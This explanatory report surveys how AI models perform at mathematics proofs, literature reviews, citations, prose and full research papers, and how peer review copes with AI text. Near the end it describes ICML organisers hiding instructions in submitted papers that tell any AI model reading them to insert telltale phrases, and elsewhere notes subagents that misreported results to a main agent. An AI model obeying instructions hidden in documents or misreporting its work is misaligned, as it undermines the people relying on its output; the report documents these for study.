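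The hypothesis may also have been within human reach. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished 900-page proof that takes a completely different approach. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford University found it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate and so isn't a neutral judge. If the draft holds up, Claude's part will be most remarkable for its speed. Shortly before, Tao had guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. Professional forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

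The part of the original objection about choosing questions has held up better. Riemann, Erdős and other people posed the famous problems that models solved in 2026, and people chose which ones to give to a model. The closest thing to an exception is Claude's August result, in which the model was asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and instead made progress on a neighbouring problem. That shows some ability to notice a promising related problem, but mathematicians had already been working on that problem for decades. New conjectures usually come from people who have struggled with old ones and developed a sense of what might be true. If models settle the old ones faster than anyone can learn from the proofs, mathematicians could run short of good questions.

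## How good are models at long-form academic writing?

Models can answer a specialist's question about the research literature about as well as a doctoral student given an hour, and sometimes better. They do much worse at writing a full literature review. In a blind comparison published in 2026, researchers who had a preference chose the human draft over the model's 77 per cent of the time. Neither study tested anything as long as a thesis, and developers have since released stronger systems.

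### What "PhD-level" measures

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Such claims usually rest on question tests, above all GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice biology, physics and chemistry questions written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting flaws found later. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, even though they spent over half an hour per question and could use the web freely.

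Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. GPT-4 got 39 per cent of them right, and leading models passed 90 per cent in late 2025. These scores shouldn't be compared with the experts' 65 per cent, which is for the full set. Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so those experts automatically score 100 per cent on it.

GPQA is a good test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't require any writing. Neither does MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question to make guessing harder (*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A doctoral candidate has to show command of a literature, cite it accurately, sustain an argument over a couple of hundred pages, contribute something new and write clearly enough for examiners to follow. Researchers have tested models on several of these skills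 separately, with very different results.

### Short answers about the literature

The most encouraging evidence comes from OpenScholar, a system that answers questions using scientific papers. It searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer from the most relevant passages, and writes up to three criticisms of the draft. It then searches again if something is missing, revises the draft, and checks that the passages support the claims.

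For *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answer 108 questions in their own fields. The participants could not use language models and took 56 minutes per answer on average. Sixteen experts, including those twelve, then compared the human answers with those of three systems. No one judged answers to their own questions.

| System | Judges preferred the system | Tie | Judges preferred the expert |
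|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with a small model (8 billion parameters) | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

GPT-4o lost to the experts on its own but beat them when it used OpenScholar, so access to the papers mattered a great deal. Length might also have swayed the judges, because OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones. Asai and colleagues therefore shortened 50 of the GPT-4o-based answers to about 333 words, close to the human average. The judges still rated 75 per cent of them as good as the expert's or better, compared with 77 per cent at full length.

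The judges most often explained their choices by how much an answer covered. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is long enough to notice a missing topic but not to read the cited papers. Some noticed that the system had cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones. The work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers still hold that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

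### Full literature reviews

Reviewing a whole field also requires deciding which work belongs together and what remains unknown. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew, drawn from well-cited survey papers on AI. Each judge saw two unlabelled drafts side by side, in random order, and chose between them on five criteria.

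Across about 3,000 judgements, judges preferred one draft overall in 904 comparisons between AI and human drafts. They chose the AI draft in 208 of these, or 23 per cent. With ties excluded in the same way, OpenScholar with GPT-4o won 75 per cent of its comparisons with human answers. The difference in tasks helps explain the gap. The people OpenScholar was compared with wrote a few hundred words in under an hour, on a question that already set the scope, whereas someone writing a review has to work out the structure as well as find the facts.

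Zhao and colleagues also converted the judgements into ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The best system overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trailed the human drafts by different amounts on each criterion:

| Criterion | GPT-5.2's deficit in points | Wins this implies against a human draft | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 155 | 29% | 83% |
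| Support for claims | 29 | 46% | 56% |
| Structure | 180 | 26% | 64% |
| Research suggestions | 249 | 19% | 56% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 22% | 86% |

They conclude that models are weakest at organising a field and spotting gaps in it. This diagnosis is less certain than the overall verdict, which is solid because experts agreed on it 86 per cent of the time. Experts often disagreed about research suggestions, and GPT-5.2 was nearly as far behind on coverage as on structure. Across systems, structure correlates most strongly with overall usefulness, at 0.99, but coverage correlates at 0.90, and ten competitors are too few to tell these correlations apart.

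*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes the same weakness from a user's perspective. In its experiment, Claude chose the most relevant papers and wrote a 1,500-word review of them. The review looked competent at first, but on closer reading it was too general about the papers it discussed.

### What model judges prefer

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model instead. Zhao and colleagues gave 500 of their comparisons to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with a minimal prompt. The experts had rated human drafts at 1,669 points and GPT-5.2 at 1,449, but Qwen3's choices put the human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2,490. Taken literally, Qwen3's ratings mean a human draft would beat GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 comparisons.

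However, the judge ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. Its only serious error was about the human writers. Developers may therefore be able to use a model judge to compare how well two models write reviews, but its judgement that a model has overtaken human writers is very weak evidence. Model judges also scored NVIDIA's olympiad proofs too high, but only by two points out of 42.

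Asking a second model doesn't fix this. Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model agreed about overall usefulness 75 per cent of the time, while Qwen3 agreed with the experts 61 per cent of the time. The two models probably favour the same kind of polish. Showing the judge similar comparisons with the experts' verdicts, along with research gaps taken from expert drafts, raised the correlation with the experts' overall ranking from 0.47 to 0.79. But this method still depends on experts, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it could favour fashionable topics and familiar ways of writing.

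### Research reports and their rubrics

Since December 2024, AI companies have sold "deep research" agents, which search the web for minutes and write long reports with citations. Several benchmarks score these reports, nearly always using a model as the judge.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes how DeepResearch Bench, one of the most widely used benchmarks, scores reports. A judge model rates each report for comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, using weights that it sets for each task. The benchmark then divides the report's score by the sum of that score and a reference report's score. A report that gets 8 where the reference gets 7 therefore receives 8/15, or 53 per cent, and 50 per cent means equal quality. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote the reference reports in April 2025. A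 score above 50 per cent therefore means that another model rated a system's reports above the ones Google's system wrote that spring. The score doesn't measure how either system compares with a person.

Newer benchmarks rely more on people. ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria written by experts, about 26 per prompt. When Sharma and colleagues introduced it in late 2025, Google's and OpenAI's agents met under 68 per cent of the criteria on average. DeepResearch Bench II takes its 9,430 criteria from investigative articles by experts, and in early 2026 the best systems satisfied fewer than half. Models have improved since, so both figures are probably out of date. DeepResearch Bench II is also a harsh test, because an expert's article meets the criteria drawn from it almost automatically, while an equally good article that took another approach would lose points.

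Rubric arithmetic causes a more serious problem. According to *Dr.Credit* (2026), ResearchRubrics adds up the weights of the criteria that apply, subtracts for faults, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a user asks whether free school breakfasts raise test scores, and good trials have found no effect. One agent writes a fluent, wide-ranging report concluding that they do, because it relies on studies of pupils who chose to eat breakfast. Another writes a thin report that gets the answer right.

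| Criterion | Weight | Fluent but wrong | Thin but right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the conclusion the trials support | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Discusses at least five studies | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives a source for each main finding | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discusses limitations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compares programmes in several countries | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Covers costs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has clear headings and a summary | 3 | 3 | 3 |
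| Total | 25 | 20 (80%) | 15 (60%) |

The wrong report wins easily even though the conclusion has the largest weight. With a 4-point penalty for claiming an effect without good evidence, it would still win by 64 to 60. A school board that followed it would waste its money, and the costs section would not make up for that. An examiner wouldn't grade such a report by adding up its merits, because most of the rest loses its value once the central claim fails.

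The rubric's author could fix this example by requiring the right conclusion for a pass, but only because the answer is already known. Nobody can write that criterion for original research. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which builds its rubrics from many expert reports, scores whether a report contains the analyses that experts usually include. It leaves the validity of the argument out of the score because its rules for judging validity need more testing. *DEER* (2025) is more detailed, with 7 dimensions, 25 sub-dimensions and 46 criteria, and measures the accuracy of the information separately from the quality of the report. But finer criteria don't remove the problem if a judge still adds up the results.

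Rubrics also favour what is easy to list. Asai and colleagues noticed that their annotators often asked for background and elaboration that a good answer didn't strictly need. Models are good at supplying background, so they gained points over systems that only answered the question. A developer who trained a model on such a rubric would be rewarding it for padding its answers.

### Invented and unsupported citations

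Citation is the part of academic writing where researchers have measured errors most precisely. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's did not exist. A year later, Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o without search invented 79 per cent of its references in computer science and 95 per cent in biomedicine. These were specialists' questions that called for recent papers, so GPT-4o wasn't necessarily worse than GPT-4.

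Models still invent references when they work from memory. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models produced invalid citations at rates from 14 to 95 per cent. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models to supply it without web access. Overall, 55 per cent of the responses named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35 per cent.

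Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reference in only 10 per cent of its responses, but it declined to answer 52 per cent of the time. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model, getting every detail right in 55 per cent of responses. Many references to real papers listed the correct first author but invented co-authors, a mistake that a reader checking quickly would miss.

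The test was strict about citation details, but it counted any real paper, even one that didn't support the passage. It was also unnatural, because it required models to recall author lists and identification numbers from memory. A scholar would do badly at that too, and would look these details up instead.

Models that can search do much better, though they still make mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten search-enabled systems cited. It counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 per cent of links counted as invented. Gemini Deep Research did worst, citing an average of 113 links per report, about 15 of them apparently invented. OpenAI's agent cited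 an average of 41, of which one or two were apparently invented.

Gemini Deep Research also had one of the top quality scores on DeepResearch Bench, whose reference reports come from the same product. So a report can score very well for insight and readability even when nearly one in five of its links is broken, either because the link was invented or because the page has since gone offline.

Dead links were easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let three models test their links with a small program and correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same check but kept proposing links that had already failed it.

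A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. Asai and colleagues measured support with a score that combines the share of claims with a supporting citation and the share of citations that support their claim. The small version of OpenScholar invented no references, yet it scored 48 out of 100 for support in computer science. That score is probably too low, because the measure treats each sentence separately and can miss a supporting citation in the next one. Even so, giving a model search and a checking tool nearly solves the problem of invented references, but not the problem of citations that don't support the claim.

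People don't always catch these errors either. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Topaz and colleagues mention a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

### Prose

The most careful blind test of prose covers literary rather than academic writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes and three 2024 models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training and 516 other college-educated readers each saw a human passage and a model's passage without knowing which was which.

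The models first worked from instructions and examples. Then the team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The study reports its main results as odds ratios, which convert into these shares of comparisons won by the AI passage:

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
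| Trained readers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Before the models were fine-tuned, the two groups disagreed about the quality of the same passages. Trained readers clearly preferred the human writers, while general readers slightly preferred the models. General readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

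Fine-tuning won over the trained readers. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, partly because they had fewer clichés. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author. GPT-4o could evidently write better than it normally did, and training on more human text of the right kind was enough to make it do so.

The models competed only with people imitating a famous author, not with the author. The result is also weak evidence about academic prose, because a 450-word passage doesn't need a plot or a literature review.

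Meanwhile, people who read a lot of AI text have kept complaining about it. In July 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #176 Part 1* that AI prose, especially Claude's, was increasingly hard to read, but wondered whether anyone else minded. Grunewald (2026) objects in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive* that AI writing is vague, and wrong in ways that are hard to notice. He accepts AI for research and for edits that a person approves one by one. In November, Fogarty (2026) reported in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* that the start-up investor Y Combinator thought it was. That month, Mowshowitz called the state of AI writing "remarkably bad".

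Others quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter disagree. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks finds Google's new Gemini Neon great at writing, and the journalist Kelsey Piper rates OpenAI's Astra far above other models for prose. These are impressions, and none of these critics was reading blind. They are also subject to a selection effect, because people recognise AI text by its bad habits and may never notice the AI text that lacks them. But the complaint about AI prose matches what trained readers found in the blind test of prompted models, so prejudice alone is unlikely to explain it.

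### A long argument, something new, and a real examination

There is least evidence on whether models can keep an argument consistent across chapters, which is what most distinguishes a thesis. The studies of literature synthesis use texts from a few hundred words up to the length of a review, and the rubrics are mostly lists of things a report should contain. An argument in a thesis can fail because chapter six relies on a definition that the writer changed in chapter three without saying so. A reader has to compare the two chapters to notice this, so applying a checklist to each chapter separately would not reveal the problem.

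The research suggestions in LitReview Arena partly test originality, and models did badly on them, but the experts agreed with one another only 56 per cent of the time about which suggestions were better. Mathematics gives much stronger evidence that a model can contribute something new. It also shows that a new result can arrive without a readable explanation. A week after Alpöge and Claude released their proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians still lacked a complete account that a person could read.

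No thesis written mainly by AI is widely known to have passed a real doctoral examination. This is weak evidence that it can't be done, because a candidate who had done it would have good reason to hide it. In many countries the candidate must also defend the thesis in person, so a pass would partly reflect how well the candidate understood it. Researchers could test the writing alone by giving examiners unlabelled human and AI theses. Each thesis would take days to read, which may be why researchers use short excerpts much more often.

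### Does the lack of an automatic check explain the gap?

Judging by the expert verdicts of 2026 and the persistent complaints, models have very likely improved more slowly at academic writing than at mathematics. The best AI score at the mathematics olympiad rose from 28 points to the maximum of 42 in two years, under rules that hardly changed. Writing has no comparable series of results, so nobody can say exactly how much slower its progress has been.

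The usual explanation is that a program can check a proof but not an essay. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* makes the strong claim that training can teach skills with verifiable answers but not the judgement behind good writing. The evidence on citations fits this explanation well. Once models could use a program to identify dead links, nearly all the dead links disappeared, but it remained doubtful whether the sources supported the claims, which is harder to check. The evidence on coverage and structure fits less well. A program can check coverage far more easily than structure, yet GPT-5.2 trailed people by almost the same amount on both.

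The fine-tuning experiment is evidence against the strong version. GPT-4o was trained only to predict the words of good authors, with no program checking whether its sentences were good, and its prose improved enough to win over trained readers. Experts also agree about the overall usefulness of a literature review 86 per cent of the time, so their judgements could be used for training, but they are expensive to collect. Zhao and colleagues needed 105 specialists for about 3,000 judgements, whereas a program can mark that many answers to contest problems almost for free.

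Developers train assistants partly on the preferences of ordinary raters, which may even have made the assistants' prose worse. If those raters resemble the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, they slightly prefer the style that trained readers reject, and training on their preferences would strengthen that style. Consistent with this, Piper finds that models write better fiction when asked to predict how an existing scene continues than when asked to write one, which brings out their usual flourishes. The same pattern could have other causes, such as developers caring more about code than prose.

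If models write mediocre prose because training lacks a reliable check on its quality, the prose should stay mediocre until someone builds a reliable judge of writing. If the problem is whose taste the models learn, a developer could fix much of it by paying fewer and better readers. Training one base model twice, once on the choices of general raters and once on those of trained editors, would show which cause matters more.

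## Do papers written by AI hold up under expert review?

Papers that an AI system both researched and wrote have mostly failed when experts read them closely. One did score well enough for a conference workshop in 2025. In the most thorough test since, two research teams gave leading models a question they had just answered themselves, then rejected both resulting papers. Models also write a growing share of the text in ordinary papers, and editors can no longer judge from the prose how much care went into a paper.

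### How an automated research system works

The best-documented system is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. The program calls several language models in a fixed order and works only on machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases.

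The system first proposes research ideas in a field the user names, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan of experiments. It then searches a database of papers and drops any idea that looks too much like existing work.

It then runs the experiments. The first version needed starting code from a person and, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), often experimented short-sightedly. The second version writes its own code and explores several variations at once. If a variation crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair it. If it runs, a model that can read images checks the graphs for missing labels and misleading displays. Another model picks the most promising variations to develop. In one run, the system tested whether slowing down part of a model's learning would stop the model from relying on shortcuts. It built a set of handwritten digits in which colour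 gave away the answer, fixed a crash, added photographs of faces and then evened out the colours across the digits.

In the third phase, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and graphs. It searches the literature for citations in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each one. Finally, a model writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

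Lu and colleagues report that this automated reviewer predicts conference decisions about as well as people do. Both get a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, which is the average of the share of accepted papers they would accept and the share of rejected papers they would reject. But they make opposite mistakes:

| Reviewer | Would accept, of papers the conference accepted | Would accept, of papers the conference rejected |
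|---|---|---|
| A second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 48% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025 papers) | 83% | 52% |

At a conference that accepts 32 per cent of submissions, only about 43 per cent of the papers this automated reviewer recommends would be accepted. Lu and colleagues use its scores to argue that the AI Scientist's papers improve with each generation of models and are approaching the borderline for workshops. As with the model judge of literature reviews, the scores are better evidence of how the generations rank than of how their papers compare with a human standard.

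### One workshop paper out of three

Sakana AI's team submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 (two weak accepts and an accept). The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) described the result as the first of its kind that the company knew of.

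The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. Even if each of the system's three papers had only a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would be accepted was 66 per cent. The workshop also suited the system unusually well because it collected ideas that had failed, and the accepted paper reported one. The team's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

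People also helped choose the papers, picking the most promising outputs at each stage without changing them. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, but alongside others and at greater cost. Because of the filtering, the result shows the system's best work but not how often it produces work that good. The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* adds that the successful paper contained errors.

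In March 2026, *Nature* published a human-written article about the system, so the journal's reviewers did not hold the AI's own paper to its standard.

In a less encouraging outside test, *MLReplicate* (2026) used three automated reviewers to score 37 papers from the AI Scientist's second version and several rival systems. No system averaged more than 2 out of 4. However, the AI Scientist described in *Nature* ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer models might do better.

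### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a newer agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, further credit for renting chips, and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

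| Criterion | Personas | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Of the eleven collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews, and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

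The agent ran into trouble when those ideas failed. In the work on unfamiliar data, it tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail. In the personas run, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on a method after five. It studied five main traits that looked hand-picked, used little training data and relied on a measure that might have been circular.

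The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. But it mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, to check whether their set-up had caused the first agent's poor results. The new agent spent its budget in just over two days. It found a real-world dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial changes, but its experiments were still too small to settle anything and it contributed nothing new.

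These results should be read with caution because the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are also publicly sceptical that runaway progress in AI research is near. The instructions required a paper, so an agent with no good result had to write up a bad one. But the reviewers objected to basic choices of data and to conclusions that didn't follow, which are hard to explain as matters of taste. The study is solid evidence about how the agents of mid-2026 performed on these two questions, but weaker evidence about later agents.

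Reassuringly, the agents didn't falsify their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases a subagent misreported something, and the main agent caught it each time.

### A conference for AI authors, and trials with hidden names

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete. Three models reviewed all 253, human experts read the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

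The human co-authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done. Papers for which AI did at least 95 per cent of every stage made up 23.3 per cent of submissions (roughly 59 papers) but 14.9 per cent of accepted papers (roughly 7). The organisers therefore accepted about 12 per cent of these papers and 21 per cent of the rest. Human help may well have improved the papers, but with such small numbers the gap could be due to chance. An automatic check found at least one suspicious reference in more than half of the submissions.

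The model reviewers' scores varied widely. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human expert suspected that the paper reported only favourable results. Human reviewers found some of the papers technically correct but uncreative.

Everyone at Agents4Science knew who had written the papers. Hiding the names should remove any bias this causes, but only if reviewers can't guess who wrote what. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts read research proposals without being told who wrote them, and correctly identified 79 per cent of the AI proposals and 72 per cent of the human ones. A reviewer who dislikes AI writing, or is tired of it, could therefore still let that affect their judgement in a blind trial.

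*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) describes a trial that made it harder to guess which papers were written by AI. Ten experts rated five AI papers and fifteen well-cited human papers, all stripped of their original fonts and layout. The AI papers all tackled one classic task, detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Because the problem was already fixed, the trial could test execution and writing but hardly tested the choice of question, where the agents in the NeurIPS test went wrong.

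The University of Zurich's Project APE, which generates economics papers that evaluate government policies, also hides authorship when it compares them with published work. However, the judge is Google's Gemini 3 Flash (*An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers*, 2026). Another model judge overwhelmingly preferred AI literature reviews to the human ones that experts favoured, so a win for Project APE's papers would mean little until economists confirmed it.

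### How much of the literature contains AI text?

Far more papers come from people who do the research themselves and use a model to help with the text. Few authors disclose this, so researchers estimate the share from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in 10 of every 1,000 abstracts that people write, and in 110 of every 1,000 that a model has rewritten. If it now appears in 30 of every 1,000 abstracts, a model has rewritten about 20 per cent of them, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30. Real estimates combine many words. They can miss a model's text that an author has edited heavily, and they can wrongly include text by people who have picked up a model's vocabulary.

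Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from unusual increases in word frequency that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Weixin Liang and colleagues put the share in computer science at up to 22 per cent by September 2024. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review, and editors say it’s making science harder* that by February 2026, most submissions to *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, contained some AI text. These figures come from different fields and detectors, so they don't form a single trend line, but there is little doubt that AI use is rising.

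### When polished language stopped signalling quality

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied how LLM use affects the research record. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To train a detector of LLM-written text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those of the originals. They counted an author as an LLM adopter from the first paper the detector flagged. The commentary *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) points out that AI detectors are notoriously unreliable for judging individual papers. The study's conclusions are about averages over many papers, so individual detection errors affect them less.

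After adopting language models, researchers posted between 36 and 60 per cent more papers than similar authors who hadn't adopted them, depending on the archive. The increase was largest, up to 89 per cent, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that models save the most work for people writing in a second language. It is less certain that adoption caused the increase, because an author entering a productive period submits more papers and so has more chances of being flagged as an adopter.

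Kusumegi and colleagues measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of merit. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

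Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Precise technical writing used to take effort, so it was an imperfect sign that the authors had taken care, but a model now lets them produce it with almost no effort. Another possible explanation for the reversal is that authors edited the most complex AI-assisted abstracts least, which would make the complexity more a sign of carelessness than a disguise for it. Either way, an editor can't treat sophisticated prose as evidence that a paper is good.

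The data end before reasoning models and research agents existed, but submissions to *Organization Science* suggest that the problem has continued. They rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and Cohen reports that papers with more AI text were harder to read and more likely to be rejected. By January 2026, the readability of submissions was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier. The journal's editors don't claim that AI use by itself made the research worse, and researchers who rely more on AI may write weaker papers for other reasons.

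### What reviewers let through

Peer reviewers have missed even simple AI errors. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 53 papers with invented references, about 1 per cent of all the papers it accepted. That share is small, but an invented reference is among the easiest errors to check, because a reviewer only has to search for the title. Reviewers who miss one are unlikely to catch a subtle mistake in an experiment, and NeurIPS doesn't ask them to verify every line.

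AI also writes some of the reviews. Slashdot reports that the detection company Pangram screened 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21 per cent, or about 16,000, as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use, though the conference allowed AI for polishing.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, requires authors to review one another's work. In 2026, its organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that told any AI model reading them to include telltale phrases in its review (Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*). They caught hundreds of reviewers breaking the rules and rejected just under 500 of those reviewers' own papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). This method can't catch reviewers who delete the phrases, so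 the true number of rule-breakers was probably higher.

Researchers disagree about whether AI reviews are worse than human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the two on ICLR 2026 papers that had at least two reviews of each kind. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores were higher for the accepted paper about 80 per cent of the time, and the AI scores about 75 per cent. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because the organisers used the reviews to make the decisions and may have discounted the ones that read like AI.

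King and Worthington (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. In blind comparisons, AI reviews outperformed reviews by well-paid experts on every measure tried. King and Worthington also cite two smaller studies that disagree with each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals. The paper takes a middle position, recommending AI as a complement to human reviewers and not as a substitute.

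These studies measure different things. A strong model given a careful prompt may well write a better review than a tired academic, but a reviewer who pastes in a paper and submits the model's first answer adds little. A review can also look thorough and still misjudge whether the paper should be accepted.

### What an acceptance can show

Acceptance depends partly on chance, even for papers written by humans. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 17 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submitted ten different papers of that standard would therefore have an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

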